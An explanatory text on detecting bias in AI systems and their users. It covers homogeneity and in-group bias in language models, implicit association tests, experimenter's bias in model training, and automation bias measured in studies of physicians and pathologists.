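Free text is harder to compare. The usual method converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A group is portrayed more uniformly if its descriptions are more similar on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) warns that nobody has shown at today's scale that this score tracks how similar texts are in meaning. A few of the numbers in an embedding can dominate the score. It is safer to repeat the comparison with several embedding models and to have people read some of the pairs.

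### Do language models portray some groups as more alike?

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 for group attribution bias. They asked it for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as stories and biographies, about men and women from four American racial and ethnic groups. They collected 500 texts for each combination, or 52,000 in total. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about white Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.04 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about men.

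The model wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority, which explains part of the difference. But texts about minorities were still more alike when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other things. The racial differences appeared with all seven ways of calculating similarity. The gender differences were less stable, and among white and Asian Americans their direction depended on the embedding model.

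The pattern largely held in newer language models. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, with 200 story prompts. Five wrote more uniform stories about Black people than about white people, and five wrote more uniform stories about women than about men. In the three GPT models, stories about white women were more alike than stories about Black men, so gender mattered more than race, the reverse of the GPT-3.5 result. This reversal suggests that the size of each effect depends heavily on the model, the prompts or the embeddings.

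A model chooses each word from candidates with different probabilities. Lee and Jeon also tested whether the bias arises because those probabilities are concentrated on fewer words when the model writes about some groups. They found little such difference between races and none between the sexes. This may be why raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, had failed to remove the bias in earlier work.

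A stronger objection is that the embeddings could be biased. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) calculated the probability of differentiation from GPT-4's answers instead of using embeddings, and found that homogeneity bias was brittle. But *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found a similar pattern in five models playing people from different groups. Self-descriptions of nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters were less varied than others, and those of men were among the most varied.

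These comparisons between groups don't show how much variety there should be. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) used people's answers as a benchmark for four models speaking on behalf of various identity groups. The models' answers varied less than people's on every question. In 100 answers to a multiple-choice question, GPT-4 typically used only three of the five options. Models evidently portray people in general as too uniform, so an investigator who finds low variety for one group should check whether it is also low for the others.

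### "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models for favouritism. They had each model write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and used another model to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

Among the 56 models that could simply continue these words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of "We are" sentences would be. In human writing from the web, the odds were 68% and 70% higher, respectively. Models trained further on people's preferences, as commercial chatbots are, generally showed less bias.

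Training data affect how biased a model is. Hu and colleagues trained several older models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. This raised the odds that a "We are" sentence was positive from 86% to 361% above the odds for a "They are" sentence. It also raised the odds that a "They are" sentence was negative from 83% to 550% above the odds for a "We are" sentence. When they removed positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the tweets, a small GPT-2 model ended up about as biased as before the extra training, or less biased.

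It is less clear that the test measures favouritism towards a group. "We are" often introduces a company or club on its own website, where the text is naturally flattering. In one sentence from the study, for example, some young people describe themselves as talented and on their way up. A model can learn this pattern without favouring any group. The test would be more convincing if it used the same groups and the same kinds of text on both sides of the comparison.

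Replications have mostly used older or smaller models. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) found the same asymmetry in ten Chinese models, though it was often weaker in those trained to follow instructions. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) traced it to a small share of the internal connections in four open models, the newest being Llama 3. Interfering with those connections reduced the bias but also damaged the models' general language ability, so this is not yet a practical remedy.

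### Can a model have an in-group?

Prama and colleagues use "us vs. them" bias only for differences in output, and say that it does not imply a social identity. A model has no school, nationality or family to make it part of a group, but a prompt can assign it to one. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked models including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 to rate speakers of Straattaal, a variety of Dutch associated with young people from mixed backgrounds. The ratings were least stereotyped when the models were prompted to answer as Straattaal speakers, and most stereotyped when they were prompted to answer as outsiders. The same model can therefore show different in-group biases depending on its assigned role.

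In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran a version of Tajfel's experiment on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each model received an arbitrary group label and divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. When the models could keep nothing for themselves, the label alone often produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism. When they could keep points, the median effect among the twelve models with a clear bias fell from about 6 points to about 2.

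Chen then gave the models invented records of ten earlier rounds. In one version each group had favoured itself, and in another the model's own group had favoured the other group. The table shows the points given to the model's own group minus the points given to the other group.

| Model | Label only, nothing to keep | Label only, can keep points | Groups had favoured themselves | Own group had favoured the other |
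|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

When everyone in the record had shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. Chen concludes that the models have no fixed loyalty and copy what they have seen their group do. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own. A score of zero when a model is given only a group label is not enough to rule out favouritism, because GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 looked impartial until they received a record of favouritism. A group of cooperating models could produce such a record by itself.

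Copying a norm does not sharply distinguish models from people, since Tajfel's first explanation for the boys' choices was also a learned norm, that people should favour their own side. His boys could keep nothing for themselves either, so Chen's results with free points are the closer comparison with the original experiment. The results where generosity meant giving something up are a better guide to decisions where the same is true.

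Models' training data also includes descriptions of these experiments, which can complicate testing. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave the open model gpt-oss-120B a minimal-group task in two forms, one naming the experiment and the other presenting it as routine work. The model often refused to divide the points, and showed modest favouritism when the prompt named the experiment. Refusals were more common in some conditions than in others, so the remaining answers were a selected sample. A tester should therefore report refusals separately and use invented groups and tasks that do not resemble the textbook version.

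A model's closest equivalent to an in-group may be its family, meaning the models from the same developer. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) showed family labels to models that had to work together. It also gave some models false labels, which showed that the effect on cooperation came from the visible label, whatever the partner's actual family. A preference can also arise without labels. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* notes that models that judge text tend to prefer writing similar to their own. This matters when developers use one model to rate another's answers. They can check for it with the same table as for the résumé raters, with judges from two families in the rows, answers from the same two families in the columns, and the labels hidden.

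## How to check for implicit, confirmation and experimenter's bias

Google and psychologists use "implicit bias" to mean different things, which need different checks. In Google's crash course, it means an assumption based on a person's own experience that does not hold everywhere. For example, someone building a gesture-recognition model assumes a head shake means "no", although in some regions it means "yes". In the glossary's example, an engineer identifies wedding photos by looking for a white dress, which is customary only in certain cultures and periods.

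These builders need not be prejudiced or unaware of what they think. The first one would immediately say that a head shake means "no" if someone asked, but nobody asks, so the mistake remains.

In psychology, implicit bias is bias that people cannot report accurately even when asked. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Banaji, 1995) describes implicit cognition as the influence of past experience that a person does not remember or recognise. For example, people who have casually read a list of words later use those words more often to complete word fragments, even if they remember few of them. A stereotype could affect a manager's rating of an applicant in the same way. Greenwald and Banaji conclude that researchers need to measure implicit cognition indirectly, without asking people about their attitudes or telling them what is being studied.

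Machine-learning researchers also write about the "implicit bias" of gradient descent, which has nothing to do with people's beliefs. Gradient descent is a training method that adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its error. When many solutions fit the data equally well, it tends to reach a particular kind of solution. Suppose a model has two numbers, w₁ and w₂, and fits the data whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Both (5, 0) and (1, 2) work, but gradient descent starting from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the solution closest to its starting point.

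### Checking a builder's assumptions

A model built on the assumption that a head shake means "no" can still have high overall accuracy if few of the head shakes in the test set mean "yes". Overall accuracy can hide errors on darker faces in the same way. Measuring accuracy by region would reveal the problem, but only if the test set includes regions where a head shake means "yes" and the annotators do not share the builder's assumption.

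Builders should write down what they assume about each feature and show the list to people from outside the team. Reviewers from the same town and profession may share assumptions, so some reviewers should know the places where people will use the model.

| Feature | Written assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Head shake | It means "no" | Ask the people in the videos what they meant, and compare regions |
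| White dress | It indicates a wedding | Count white dresses in wedding photos from several cultures and decades, and in photos of other events |
| Toy poodle | The breed is aggressive | Compare breeds using records from someone with no opinion about poodles |

### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known indirect measure in psychology is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words or pictures as quickly as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share one key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and insects share a key with pleasant words.

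Suppose a participant takes 700 milliseconds per item in the first round and 850 in the second. The difference suggests this person associates pleasantness more strongly with flowers than with insects. The test only compares the two, so it does not show whether the person likes flowers or merely dislikes insects. Researchers study racial bias by replacing flowers and insects with white and Black faces or names.

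A single score on an implicit bias test is weak evidence about any one person, because the scores are not very stable. Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020), a critical blog post, cites a study of several hundred people who took such tests twice within a few days. The correlations between their two scores were 0.22 to 0.30, whereas a perfectly stable measure would give 1.

### The dispute over behaviour

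Psychologists disagree about how well the IAT predicts what people do. The main evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), by Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, found that the test predicted racial behaviour better than people's own reports did. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), by Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, found a weaker relationship and called IATs poor predictors, no better than simple questionnaires.

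Two later syntheses are larger. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 reports and 36,071 participants. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) covers 492 studies and 87,418 participants, but only some of these studies measured behaviour. In the table, the average for Kurdi and colleagues comes from Replication Index. The last column is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for.

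| Synthesis | Subject | Correlation with behaviour | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | All topics | 0.274 | 7.5% |
| The same | Race (Black and white) | 0.236 | 5.6% |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race (Black and white) | 0.148 | 2.2% |
| Kurdi and colleagues | Behaviour towards social groups | 0.097 | 0.9% |
| Forscher and colleagues | Various topics and implicit tests | 0.09 | 0.8% |

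If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.148 means that a person with an above-average score has a 55% chance of discriminating more than the average person, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. The chance is 58% at a correlation of 0.236 and 53% at 0.09.

The two estimates for race differ mainly because the teams included different correlations. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) reports that Oswald and colleagues included 33 correlations with judgements of white people or behaviour towards them, which averaged about zero. Under the selection rules of the 2009 analysis, their data gave a correlation of 0.204 for race. Greenwald and colleagues accept that both sets of rules are justifiable. They argue that even the smaller correlation matters to society, because a slight bias can affect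 many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

The critics replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the effects are small and their importance to society is unknown. Replication Index adds that a correlation between test scores and behaviour does not show that whatever the test measures causes the behaviour. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit, a non-profit that develops such tests, while Oswald and colleagues were consultants to a company offering legal services based on research into prejudice.

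Kurdi and colleagues found that the correlation depended heavily on the studies' methods. It averaged 0.37 across 13 results from the most favourable methods, such as a standard IAT and a closely matching measure of behaviour, and 0.02 across six results from the least favourable. The higher figure may be closer to what a good study would find, but it is based on few results.

Forscher and colleagues tested whether changing people's scores on implicit measures also changes their behaviour. Many procedures shifted the scores slightly, but those shifts did not explain changes in behaviour. Only 63 samples had enough data for this analysis, and nearly all the studies in the synthesis used a single short session, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed. Non-significant effects on implicit measures also appeared only about 37% as often as expected, which suggests selective reporting.

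A company should therefore not use the IAT to screen out biased annotators, or assume that a course that lowers their scores will improve their labels. It can test the labels directly instead. For instance, it could give 200 annotators the same description of a growling dog, telling a random half that the dog is a toy poodle and the other half that it is a Labrador. If 60 of the 100 in the poodle group and 45 of the 100 in the Labrador group label the dog aggressive, the estimated effect of the breed name is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points. A larger test would be needed to measure the effect precisely, but this result would show that the name affects labels, whether or not the annotators know it.

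### Association tests on word embeddings

Some psychologists now think that implicit bias mostly reflects a person's surroundings. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026), this view holds that people learn which things occur together even if they reject the resulting stereotype. Word embeddings are also learned from which words occur together, so researchers looked for the same associations in them.

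*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the word-embedding association test. It uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, the test calculates

s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

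where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. A positive value means that w is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

Suppose two flowers have values of 0.2 and 0.1, and two insects have −0.1 and −0.2. The averages are 0.15 and −0.15, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.158, so d is 0.30 / 0.158, or 1.9. When the two target sets are the same size and the standard deviation is calculated this way, d cannot exceed 2. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers reshuffle the target words between the two sets many times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original.

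Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of Implicit Association Test results with word embeddings trained on ordinary web text. In one example from *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), male words such as "brother" and "father" were closer to words about science than female words were.

The effect sizes are not directly comparable with those from human participants, because the standard deviation here measures variation across words, not participants. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes implicit and explicit bias. The embeddings can shift in the same direction whether a writer openly says that women are bad at science or just mentions more male scientists.

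### Chatbots that pass direct tests

Embedding tests are hard to apply to commercial chatbots because developers often keep the embeddings secret. Developers also train chatbots to avoid prejudiced answers, so a chatbot's answers may not match the associations in its embeddings. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a test that uses only a model's answers.

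Bai and colleagues began with GPT-4, which looked almost unbiased on standard tests. It correctly declined to choose 98% of the time when a question did not contain enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough. The researchers then gave lists of words to eight models and asked them to write one of two names or group labels after each word. The prompts covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

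In the test on gender and careers, the names might be Julia and Ben, and the words might concern weddings and offices. The score is

bias = share of Julia's words that concern weddings + share of Ben's words that concern offices − 1

The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype completely, 0 if it shows no preference, and −1 if it reverses the stereotype. In one example on gender and science, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "boy", five of them sciences, and seven to "girl", five of them humanities. The score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

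One such answer is weak evidence, because randomly assigning seven subjects to each label would produce a score at least this high 14% of the time. On race, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, which random assignment would produce only once in 12,870 attempts. Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed a consistent bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

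Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make small decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models again tended to follow stereotypes, though less strongly than with the word lists. GPT-4 was less biased when the question concerned only one person. When asked whether female students should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for humanities.

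In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. This figure probably overstates how well the word test predicts decisions elsewhere. Each decision task closely resembled the word task, and GPT-4 did both from a single prompt, so its decision may have followed from the list it had just written.

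### Criticisms and newer results

The word test has no correct answers. Nothing about an office links it to Ben, so a model that looks for a pattern will find little except the stereotype. *Could you be wrong* (2025) asked ChatGPT to reconsider its answer to one of these prompts, and concluded from the reply that ChatGPT had read the prompt as a request for stereotypical answers. A person who rejected the stereotype might also give stereotypical answers if they thought the task was a word puzzle.

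Bai and colleagues do not want every model to score zero, because a model that had never learned any stereotypes could not recognise one in a text. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training for fairness can even increase implicit bias by making models less aware of race. Such models often fail to represent race internally when a word like "black" is ambiguous, so the safeguards against racial stereotypes may not take effect.

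Other studies have also found that direct and indirect tests give different results. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the word test most of them tended to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

Reasoning before answering lowers some models' bias scores. Apsel and Jones repeated Bai's test on 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias, running each one 50 times per model with and without reasoning.

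| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI result is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in more than reasoning. The Claude comparison is better because Apsel and Jones used one model and only switched its reasoning on or off. Llama had no such switch, so they asked it to think step by step.

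They also tested neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones. For example, "cause" often precedes words like "damage", and "restore" often precedes words like "peace". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it does not seem to weaken associations in general. More likely, some models recognise social stereotypes while reasoning and avoid them. All these models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

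### What "implicit" means for a model

Bai and colleagues stress that an indirect test does not show whether a model or a person is conscious of an association. They use "implicit" to describe how they measured the bias. A high score means that a model's answers follow a stereotype in a task that does not mention prejudice. It is not evidence of a hidden opinion that contradicts the model's stated one.

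The scores are also not comparable with human IAT scores, because the IAT measures reaction times and the word test counts choices. The word test is useful as an early warning. Passing a direct test is not enough to rule out bias, because a model can refuse to agree that women are bad managers and still give Ben the management workshop.

A developer who finds a high score should next test the model on the task it will perform. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists generated text and decisions as two other places where this kind of bias appears. For a résumé filter, the developer could submit each résumé twice, changing only the name, and count how often the decision changes. A filter whose decisions don't depend on names will pass this test even if its word score is high.

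### Why Google nests the three biases

Google's glossary calls confirmation bias a form of implicit bias, and experimenter's bias a form of confirmation bias. The crash course illustrates both with a model that predicts how aggressive dogs are. The person who built the model had an unpleasant encounter with a hyperactive toy poodle as a child and has associated the breed with aggression ever since.

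That association is an implicit bias in Google's sense, because it generalises from one person's experience. It leads to confirmation bias in the data when the builder unconsciously discards features that suggest small dogs are docile. It then leads to experimenter's bias in the choice of model when the trained model still predicts that most toy poodles are docile, and the builder retrains it several times until it rates smaller poodles as more violent.

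The nesting fits this story but not every case. A builder might get a mistaken belief from a textbook instead of personal experience and still look only for evidence that supports it. Retraining a model ten times is also hard to do unconsciously, although a builder may sincerely believe that the first nine models were faulty.

Confirmation bias can skew a dataset even if every correction is right. Suppose 20 of 100 toy poodles are aggressive, and 10% of the aggressive dogs and 10% of the docile dogs are mislabeled. Two aggressive dogs are then labeled "docile" and eight docile dogs are labeled "aggressive", so the dataset contains 26 "aggressive" labels. A builder who expects poodles to be aggressive rechecks only the 74 "docile" labels and corrects the two mistakes among them. This raises the number of "aggressive" labels to 28, further from the true figure of 20.

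An investigator can detect selective rechecking by comparing how often the team rechecked labels that fitted its expectations with how often it rechecked labels that did not. The team can avoid the problem by rechecking a random sample of labels without showing the reviewer the dog's breed or the model's prediction. The simplest check on discarded features is to put them back, retrain the model and see whether its predictions for small dogs change.

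### Rosenthal's experimenter bias

In psychology, "experimenter bias" has an older meaning, associated with Robert Rosenthal. In an experiment published in 1963, Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary laboratory rats, telling some students that their rats were bred to be good at mazes and others that theirs were bred to be bad at them. The supposedly bright rats performed better, apparently because students who expected more of their rats treated them differently.

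Rosenthal's experimenters influenced the behaviour they were measuring, whereas the model builder Google describes influences only which result is kept. A dog trainer would show Rosenthal's effect by approaching poodles nervously and making them snap. Checking the labels against a video would find nothing wrong, because the recorded bites would be real. The remedy is to keep the people who handle the dogs from knowing what the researchers expect. That would not stop a builder from retraining the model until it gives the desired answer, and checking for this requires a record of every run.

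### How retraining produces a wanted result

Training usually involves some chance, such as the model's random starting values and the order of the examples. Suppose that, for this reason alone, 5% of runs rate small poodles as more aggressive. The chance that a run does not do so is 0.95, so the chance of getting the wanted result at least once in n independent runs is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Runs | Chance of at least one wanted result |
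|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |

A builder who stops at the first success needs 20 runs on average, and one who never gives up will succeed eventually.

The formula requires the runs to be independent, but runs that use the same data often are not. Suppose half of all possible datasets give the wanted result in 10% of runs and the other half never give it. The average chance per run is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success in 20 runs on a single dataset falls from 64% to 44%. Builders also often change features or settings between runs, and if they choose changes that favour the wanted result, the chance can exceed 64%.

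Choosing the most accurate of many models is normal practice and not experimenter's bias, but it can also make a model look better than it is. If 20 models are equally good and their measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best will appear almost 2 points more accurate than it is. Testing the chosen model once on fresh data removes this overestimate. Fresh data would also show whether the poodle model's predictions matched how the dogs behaved.

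### Test plans and run records

A builder can prevent most of this by writing a test plan before the first run. For the dog model, the builder might plan to train it 20 times with random starting values chosen in advance, and then compare the average predicted aggression of toy poodles and larger dogs. The plan should also specify the test data and what result would count against the builder's belief. Someone outside the team should keep a dated copy.

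A builder who needs to change the plan, for instance after finding a programming error, should record the reason and repeat all the runs the error affected, including those that gave the wanted result. Fixing errors only after disappointing runs is another form of confirmation bias.

The final report should include every run. Readers who learn that one model in 20 rated small poodles as more aggressive will get a very different impression from readers who see only that model. Having the training software save each run automatically is safer than relying on the builder's notes, because people can easily dismiss a failed run as a trial.

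An investigator who has only the finished model and its training code can still rerun the code with new random values. If the published result appears in only 5% of runs, a single new run has a 95% chance of failing to reproduce it. If several runs reproduce it, the result is probably not due to luck in training, but the data may still reflect the builder's belief. Every run would then repeat the same mistake, so the investigator also has to check the labels and the discarded features.

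## How to check for automation bias

The checks so far are for bias in how people build a dataset or a model. Automation bias usually appears later, when people use the finished model, so checking for it requires comparing their decisions before and after they see the model's output.

### Three definitions

Google's crash course defines automation bias as a tendency to favour the results of automated systems over other results, whatever the error rates of each. In its example, engineers at a sprocket factory are eager to introduce a model that spots defective teeth, until a supervisor points out that its precision and recall are both 15% lower than those of the human inspectors. Precision is the share of flagged parts that are defective, and recall is the share of defective parts that are flagged.

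Suppose 100 parts in a batch are defective and the inspectors have 80% precision and recall. They flag 100 parts, of which 80 are defective. The model, with 68% precision and recall, also flags 100 parts, but only 68 are defective. It misses 12 more defects than the inspectors and raises 12 more false alarms.

The engineers' mistake in the example is preferring a worse system, not accepting a particular wrong output. To check for this kind of automation bias, it is enough to test the model and the inspectors on the same parts and compare their error rates before choosing between them.

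The glossary defines automation bias as favouring a system's recommendations over other information even when the system makes errors. This definition fits a doctor who follows a wrong suggestion on a screen, but it could also cover sensible behaviour, because every system makes some errors. For example, a clerk who is right 80% of the time will make fewer mistakes by always following a system that is right 95% of the time.

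Automation bias is the habit of using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for and weighing information. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s in human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two kinds of error that this habit leads to in clinical work. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

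Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. They argue that both depend on where people direct their attention. On this view, people show automation bias when they neglect other evidence, so relying on a system that performs better than they do is not necessarily a bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

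### Measuring reliance in steps

1. Give people cases with known answers, and record each person's answer before they see any advice.
2. Show them the system's advice.
3. Let them keep or change their answer, and record the final one.
4. Keep only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

The remaining cases give two rates:

adoption = people who switched to the right answer / people who were wrong and received correct advice

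resistance = people who kept the right answer / people who were right and received incorrect advice

Someone who uses advice perfectly scores 100% on both adoption and resistance. Someone who always follows the system scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse.

Recording the first answer matters because agreement alone is poor evidence that the system influenced the person. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. But if a person and a system are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they will agree 82% of the time even if the person never sees the system's answers.

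### A worked example with 46 physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that followed this procedure with 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases, for a total of 736 decisions. After giving a first answer to each question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search medical texts and cites the passages it relied on. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer.

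The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Adoption was 110 out of 171, or 64%, and resistance was 31 out of 48, or 65%. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. Physicians who always copied it would have been more accurate than the actual physicians, although their resistance would have been zero. Physicians who used its advice perfectly would have been right in 692 cases, or 94%. Neither accuracy nor resistance alone is enough to judge how well people use a system.

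All the physicians saw CORA's advice, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look at the question. The table offers some evidence that a second look had little effect. When CORA was also wrong, physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong first answers, though those questions were probably harder than average. When CORA agreed with a right first answer, physicians abandoned it in only 6 of 473 cases, compared with 17 of 48 when CORA disagreed.

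The citations made a large difference:

| Did any citation seem to support CORA's answer? | Correct advice adopted | Incorrect advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians' reliance was "discriminating rather than indiscriminate deference". In their view, automation bias would produce high adoption and almost no resistance. This is a demanding standard for identifying automation bias, since human-factors researchers would count each of the 17 abandoned answers as an error of commission.

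The conclusion is also weaker for the cases with apparently supportive citations. In those cases, the physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time and gave in to incorrect advice 65% of the time, so whether the advice was right made only a small difference to whether they followed it. Without such citations, the figures were 34% and 8%.

These comparisons don't show that the citations caused the deference, because the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more favorably. Chanda and colleagues would need to assign good and bad citations at random to show causation. The sample is also small, with 48 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for overall resistance is wide, from 51% to 78%.

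A similar test is likely to have this problem, because an accurate system rarely gives bad advice. Estimating a resistance rate near 65% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 cases in which the person is right and the system is wrong. In this test, one decision in 15 was of this kind, so a similar test would need more than 1,300 decisions. Adding wrong advice on purpose reduces that number, but it is safe only in a simulation, and too many obvious errors may make people unusually suspicious.

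### Numerical answers and missing warnings

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

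In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make estimates from 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In a statistical analysis of the experts' final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

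This measure and the two rates can't detect errors of omission, because they require the system to give advice. To find those errors, an investigator needs cases in which the system should raise an alarm but doesn't. Suppose readers without a system find 80 of 100 fractures, and similar readers find only 60 of the same fractures when a system has marked none of them. The missing alarms then account for about 20 missed fractures. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, reports that this happens in practice, with readers' accuracy falling sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

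### Why the rates differ so much

Published figures for automation bias range from a few per cent to well over half. Much of the difference comes from what researchers count.

Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of 7%. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong together with the AI. They treated an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold used in genetic testing. The 560 include all the cases in which this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If Chanda and colleagues had divided their 17 abandoned answers by all 736 decisions, they would have reported 2% instead of 35%.

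The 7% may also include ordinary variation. An expert who says 24% one week might say 26% two weeks later, even without advice. In the same study, 29 switches went from wrong to right, fewer than the 38 harmful ones, although the AI reduced the experts' average error.

Other experiments compare how accurate people are when they receive correct advice and when they receive incorrect advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

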